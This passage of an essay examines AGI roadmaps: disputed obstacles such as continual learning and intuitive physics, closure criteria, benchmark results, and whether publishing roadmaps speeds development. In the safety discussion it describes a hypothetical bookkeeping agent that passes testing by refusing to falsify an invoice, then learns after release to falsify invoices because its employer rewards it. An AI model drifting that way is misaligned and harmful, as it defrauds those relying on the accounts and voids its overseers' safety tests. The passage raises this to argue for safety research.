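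The standard for AGI can also change. When OpenAI presented GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI would arrive when AI learned continuously. Second Thoughts reported that its writer had never heard him mention this gap before. Hassabis asks whether an AI could invent Go or discover relativity from what Einstein knew. Very few people could do either, so this is a much higher standard than matching people in general.

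A new entry on a roadmap can be a discovery rather than an evasion, because some gaps become visible only after others close. Second Thoughts compares this to computer graphics in the 1980s and 1990s, when each year's images looked realistic until the next year's showed what had been missing. Readers can tell a discovery from an evasion by checking whether the author stated beforehand what would count as success.

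Patel partly avoids this problem. He expects companies to release a broken early version of continual learning before a good one, and his 2032 bet describes what the good one must do. Douglas's term "satisfying" is less precise. If a company releases an agent with limited learning in December 2026, Douglas could call it satisfying, Patel could call it the broken early version, and neither would have to admit a mistake.

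In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard published a list of six unsolved problems, including continual learning, generalisation and learning from video. Bouchard wrote that language models had made no progress on any of the six, and that AGI was therefore very unlikely within five to ten years. The post gave no way to test this strong claim, and one reader replied with praise. Greenblatt had already given a stronger answer in his reply to Patel, where he argued that models were worse than people at checking their own work and learning from few examples, but that these were differences of degree and models were improving at both.

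Later results also count against the claim that there has been no progress. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness, which is hard to explain without some improvement in generalisation. This result does not show that the problem is solved, and it has little bearing on learning from video.

Bouchard would not have to accept even this much, because the post argues that progress on such problems should mostly be judged qualitatively and warns against measuring it too early. The warning is reasonable, since a bad test can be worse than none. But without any test, a claim of no progress is as hard to check as a company's claim that a solution is near. Under Bouchard's definition of continual learning, in which training never ends, the gains in *EdgeBench* would not count.

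### Whether to publish the map

Public lists of obstacles can help people prepare. That is the purpose of Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries, and Goel also wanted the discussion to be public. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at the CoLLAS conference on lifelong learning, argues for safety research in particular. Many methods for testing and aligning models assume one fixed model. If agents keep changing after release, researchers will need new methods, and it would help to start developing them before such agents are widely used.

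The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that if models keep learning after release, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid, Transformer reports. For example, a bookkeeping agent that refused to falsify an invoice during testing could later learn that its employer rewards it for doing so. Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that one way to make AI safe might be to leave out continual learning. A society can consider that option only if people outside the companies know that continual learning is a choice.

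The main argument against publishing a roadmap is that it also shows developers where to work, a risk Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge. If a list draws money and researchers to continual learning, agents may learn on the job before anyone knows how to test them. Bing Liu's answer when Transformer asked him about the consequences of his field gives some reason for concern. He said that researchers just kept pushing and that others, such as politicians, might have to deal with the results.

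Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, objects to continual learning itself. He fears that companies would use rapid, personal feedback as social media companies do, and would rather they not offer continual learning to the public under present incentives. This is an argument against releasing such systems, so someone could accept it and still want a public list that warns of them.

When Patel asked Sutskever how models might learn more like people, Sutskever answered that he had many opinions but that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail". He didn't say whether he was worried about competitors or about safety. In the same interview, he said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, because people find powerful AI hard to imagine until they see it. He thought an essay about future AI has much less effect than a working system. Patel added that aeroplanes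 and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, found faults and corrected them.

How much a publication speeds up development depends on what it contains. Researchers had studied continual learning for decades before Patel's essay, so naming it as a gap gave developers little technical help. An experiment showing that continual learning is the main bottleneck would help them more, and a working method would help them most. The essay may still have drawn attention to the problem. Altman named the same gap two months later, but there is no evidence that he got the idea from Patel.

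A roadmap's effect on safety also depends on who uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing one brings continual learning forward by two months but lets safety researchers start a year earlier, giving them a net gain of ten months to prepare. If only developers use the roadmap, safety researchers lose two months instead. Publishing is therefore easier to defend when the roadmap proposes safety tests as well as listing obstacles, and when someone is ready to fund that work.

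## Checking and revising a roadmap

A roadmap can go out of date within months. On ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the abstract puzzles, AI systems scored 3.0% in May 2025 and 92.5% in July 2026. That is an average gain of 6.4 percentage points a month, so a roadmap revised once a year could have listed a score more than 75 points too low. Bakshi's 2026 paper on the 23 constraints still relied on a best score of about 24%.

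In each puzzle, the system is given a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A score of 92.5% is good evidence that a system can do this, provided the test puzzles were not in its training data. It is weaker evidence of general reasoning, because developers can generate unlimited practice puzzles in the same format. The grids also contain everything needed to solve the puzzle, whereas a bookkeeper first has to find out which facts matter.

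The successor, ARC-AGI-3, requires a system to discover the rules by playing, and GPT-5.6 Sol still did badly with the standard harness. A careful editor would have closed the roadmap's entry for fixed grid puzzles in July but kept one open for discovering rules through action. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3, so the second entry needed revising too.

The ARC-AGI-2 score also doesn't show why models improved. Researchers could check whether perception still limits them by repeating the enlarged-grid experiment from AI Frontiers with current models. If the models do equally well on both grid sizes, grid size no longer limits them.

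### Fixing the test in advance

A closure criterion is a test, fixed in advance, that decides when an obstacle counts as overcome. It stops an author from choosing whichever result suits the argument later. For the bookkeeping agent, the criterion for one obstacle might look like this:

| Part of the criterion | Memory of earlier months |
|---|---|
| Task | Correct the accounts using an invoice that the agent handled at least 60 days earlier |
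| Conditions | A named harness, saved files allowed, no human help |
| Threshold | 59 correct out of 59 |
| Cases | An outside accountant writes them and keeps the answers private |
| Second test | Another firm's accounts, in different software |
| Review | Every three months |

The conditions matter because the dispute over GPT-5's memory score was largely about whether outside files should count. The threshold is 59 cases because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time gets n independent cases right in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. A perfect result on 59 cases is therefore fairly strong evidence that the agent's true success rate is above 95%. Ten cases are too few, because an agent with a 95% success rate would get them all right about 60% of the time.

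The *Leaderboard* from Meta's AI research group, FAIR, scores IntPhys 2 submissions on 344 videos of physically possible and impossible events. Meta keeps the answers private, so developers can't train on them. A system that guesses will average 50%, but luck can move its score by about five points in either direction, so a criterion based on this test should require a score well above 55%.

The threshold must also allow for faulty questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K, another set of mathematics problems. If the answer key is wrong for 42% of the questions, a system that answers everything correctly could score as low as 58%. With a threshold of 95%, the obstacle would then stay on the roadmap until a system reproduced errors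 in the answer key.

### Confirming that an obstacle has gone

When systems saturate a benchmark (score close to the maximum), the editor needs a second test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the editor gives a 50% chance that an obstacle is gone. Suppose also that a system with the ability passes the benchmark 95% of the time, and a system without it passes 40% of the time through leaked answers or shortcuts. A pass then raises the chance that the obstacle is gone to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.2), or about 70%.

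Suppose the second test has different weaknesses, and that systems with the ability pass it 90% of the time, while systems without it pass 20% of the time. If a system passes this test too, the chance that it has the ability rises to 91%. If it fails, the chance falls to 23%. But if the second test uses the same leaked answers as the first, another pass adds almost no evidence. The editor should look for a test by different people, in a different format, with new questions.

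One useful test format pairs two nearly identical videos with the same question but opposite answers. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains that a model must answer both correctly, which makes it much harder to succeed through superficial clues. A system that guesses at random gets both right 25% of the time, and one that misses the difference and gives the same answer twice scores zero.

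A second test can also show that a roadmap entry was too broad. Stanford HAI reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while AI models still could not reliably tell the time. An editor who had marked "reasoning" as solved after the medal would have needed to split the entry into narrower ones.

### Keeping dated versions

Each version of a roadmap needs a date, and old versions should stay available so readers can see what the author believed before the results came in. A separate changelog should list every entry the author adds, deletes, merges, closes or reopens, and give the reason for each change.

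A roadmap that keeps its earlier forecasts alongside the latest ones lets readers see whether a milestone is getting closer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares forecasts that machine-learning researchers made in 2016 and 2019. In 2016, their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of handling phone banking by the middle of 2022. In 2019, the date was late 2025, three and a half years later. Only three years had passed between the forecasts, so the milestone seemed further away than before.

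The comparison also has gaps. Forecasts for winning at StarCraft and at the World Series of Poker are available only from 2016, and a forecast for finding software vulnerabilities only from 2019. A blank cell could mean that AI had already reached the milestone, that the researchers dropped the question, or that they had not yet thought of it. The record of changes should state the reason, because these possibilities have very different implications for the map's accuracy.

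### The 2009 scenarios

Ten years after the workshop in Tennessee, Gruetzemacher and Paradice checked its seven scenarios against recent progress. They estimated that systems that had learned Atari games, Go and StarCraft called 43.75% of the map into question. They estimated that language models that could manage elementary reading comprehension raised the total to "arguably" over 50%, although their abstract gives the figure as up to 50%.

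In a footnote, they warned that it would be extreme to treat these numbers as realistic indicators of progress towards human-level AI, and equally extreme to dismiss them. The first warning is well founded. 43.75% is exactly seven sixteenths, so it probably measures the share of a 16-cell grid that the video-game scenario covers. The scenario covers so much of the grid because it spans every level of development. Counted as one scenario out of seven, it would be only 14% of the map. The game-playing systems of 2019 also fell short of the scenario, because developers trained a separate system for each game.

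The grades in the next table are judgements based on evidence up to October 2026.

| Scenario | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Partly met | Astra learned most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, but these are simple grid games without sound |
| Preschool | Not shown | Robot arms moved unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, with people choosing the intermediate stages |
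| Stories and scenes | Partly met | Models retell stories well but have trouble with physical events in videos |
| Reading | Met | GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing in 2025 |
| School | Partly met | Models solve very hard exam problems, but a school year also requires lasting learning |
| Wozniak test | Not shown | Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen takes much more than moving one object |
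| Employment test | Not met | People had to step in on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI |

Reading is the only scenario that machines have clearly passed, although the map's vertical axis places it above preschool. They mastered a skill of later childhood before many skills of early childhood, so the order of child development was a poor guide to the order of progress in AI. The scenarios have held up better than that ordering, since four of the seven still describe something that present systems can't do or have only partly done in a simpler setting, and the employment test remains a useful end goal.

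### The limitations from Cremer's interviews

Some of the limitations that Cremer's experts named can be graded using the one-line definitions in the related list by Cremer and Whittlestone. The evidence on images includes *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a test of weaknesses in models that handle images and text. Most of the newer models tested scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still well below full marks.

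| Limitation | What the system should be able to do | Grade in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Build and analyse correct sentences | Overcome |
| Reading comprehension | Follow narratives, themes and characters in long texts | Largely overcome, though very long texts still cause trouble |
| Mathematical reasoning | Develop and search for proofs, and follow deductions | Overcome at the level of school olympiads |
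| Visual question answering | Answer open-ended questions about a picture | Partly overcome; errors remain on *Blind-Spots-Bench* and in telling the time |
| Object permanence | Represent objects as still existing when out of sight | Not shown; IntPhys 2 tests this directly |
| Continual learning | Keep learning as new data arrives | Partly overcome if saved notes count, otherwise open |

The limitations that involve only text have largely disappeared, while those that involve vision or lasting experience remain at least partly unsolved. This pattern would have been hard to predict from the list, which presented all the entries together.

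Many of the other entries are too vague to grade. "Common sense" means having background beliefs useful across domains, but the definition does not specify which domains. "Efficient learning" means learning from small amounts of data, without specifying how small. "Learning in simulation" requires a system to learn "all relevant experience" from a simulated environment, and nobody can check that a system has learned everything relevant.

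Some of these entries need only a number and a task to become testable. For example, "efficient learning" could become "applies a new tax rule correctly after five worked examples". Others, such as conscious perception, should go on a separate list of open questions until someone proposes a test.

### The predictions of October 2025

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close the gaps in visual reasoning, spatial memory, hallucination (the invention of facts) and intuitive physics. They gave no separate dates for these gaps, so a gap that remains after one year does not refute their expectation, though the amount of progress in that year can make it more or less plausible.

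*Blind-Spots-Bench* suggests that visual reasoning has moved in the predicted direction, but none of its results show that the gap has closed. The roadmap's own baseline is hard to update because GPT-5's SPACE score came from internal tests at the Center for AI Safety on only part of the benchmark, and a score from another laboratory might cover different questions.

Spatial memory has a similar problem. An editor should leave this entry open until someone has tested a current model on the same MindCube questions as GPT-5, under the same conditions, because general progress in vision doesn't show how well the model would do on them.

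A fair test of hallucination should measure correct answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 50 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines the other 20. Its developers then make it so cautious that it answers ten correctly, gets five wrong and declines 85. Its error rate falls from 30% to 5%, but it becomes much less useful. A lower error rate alone would therefore not confirm Khoja and Hiscott's prediction, and the closure criterion should set a minimum share of correct answers as well as a maximum share of wrong ones. SimpleQA, the benchmark they used, can provide both figures.

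There is more evidence on intuitive physics. The best models of 2025 barely beat chance on IntPhys 2, which tests four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another. Khoja and Hiscott wrote that they would not be surprised by significant improvement, which is a weaker claim than predicting that the gap will close.

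Two tests in other formats found a similar weakness. In *WorldBench* (2026), models from 2025 did only slightly better than chance on questions about physical scenes. The paper's text lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best model, with 49.72%, but its table gives Claude Sonnet 4 50.27%. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for numerical answers to over 3,300 problems based on videos. The models often sounded plausible but got the numbers wrong, and they relied more on remembered facts about the world than on the videos.

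Models that generate videos may encode more physics than they use. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran the generation process backwards on real videos of possible and impossible events to recover a model's internal states. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the two kinds of event using only those states.

On two older tests, the probes were right 81.27% of the time for the video generator WAN and 71.36% of the time for a version of Meta's V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed videos that the generators take as input did no better than chance, so the information must have arisen inside the generators, although nobody had trained them to judge physical plausibility. On IntPhys 2, a harder test, the probes were right only about 55% to 68% of the time.

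These results don't close the gap. A probe shows only what a trained classifier can extract from a model, and Esmati and colleagues note that the generators' own videos can still break physical laws. But the results do suggest that developers might find a method that makes models use this information. Khoja and Hiscott would then need to say whether that method was ordinary research or a breakthrough. Unless they define these terms in advance, almost any method could count as ordinary research once it worked.

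### Three kinds of error

A roadmap can be right to list an obstacle that researchers later overcome. Cremer's experts named grammar as a limitation in 2019 or early 2020, and they may have been right at the time. A roadmap is wrong if it lists something that was never an obstacle, assumes the wrong route past a real one, or leaves one out.

Architecture search, which Cremer and Whittlestone define as the ability to choose the best network design for a task automatically, may never have been an obstacle. Developers have since made great progress in text, images and programming without it, using Transformers, a design that people chose. Automatic search could still matter for general agents. The editor should move such an entry to the record of deletions and give the reason, so that someone can restore it if new evidence appears.

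Reading was a real obstacle, but developers overcame it by training models on huge amounts of text, not by the routes in the 2009 map or Facebook's roadmap. In this case, the editor must close the entry and also check every other entry that assumed the old route. A child who reads well can usually also stack blocks and find a hidden toy, but a model trained on text may be unable to do either.

Hallucination is an example of an obstacle missing from Cremer and Whittlestone's list of 34. The closest entry is uncertainty estimation, the ability to represent and consider different types of uncertainty, but a model can estimate its uncertainty well and still state an invented fact. Hallucination became much more important once models could write fluent answers on almost any subject.

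A record of the obstacles added to a roadmap gives forecasters some idea of how many not yet identified to expect, so they can rely less on judgement than Lifland and FutureSearch did. If a roadmap had gained two entries a year for five years, its editor could reasonably expect about two more in the next year, and could use the time it took to overcome earlier additions as a first estimate of the delay.
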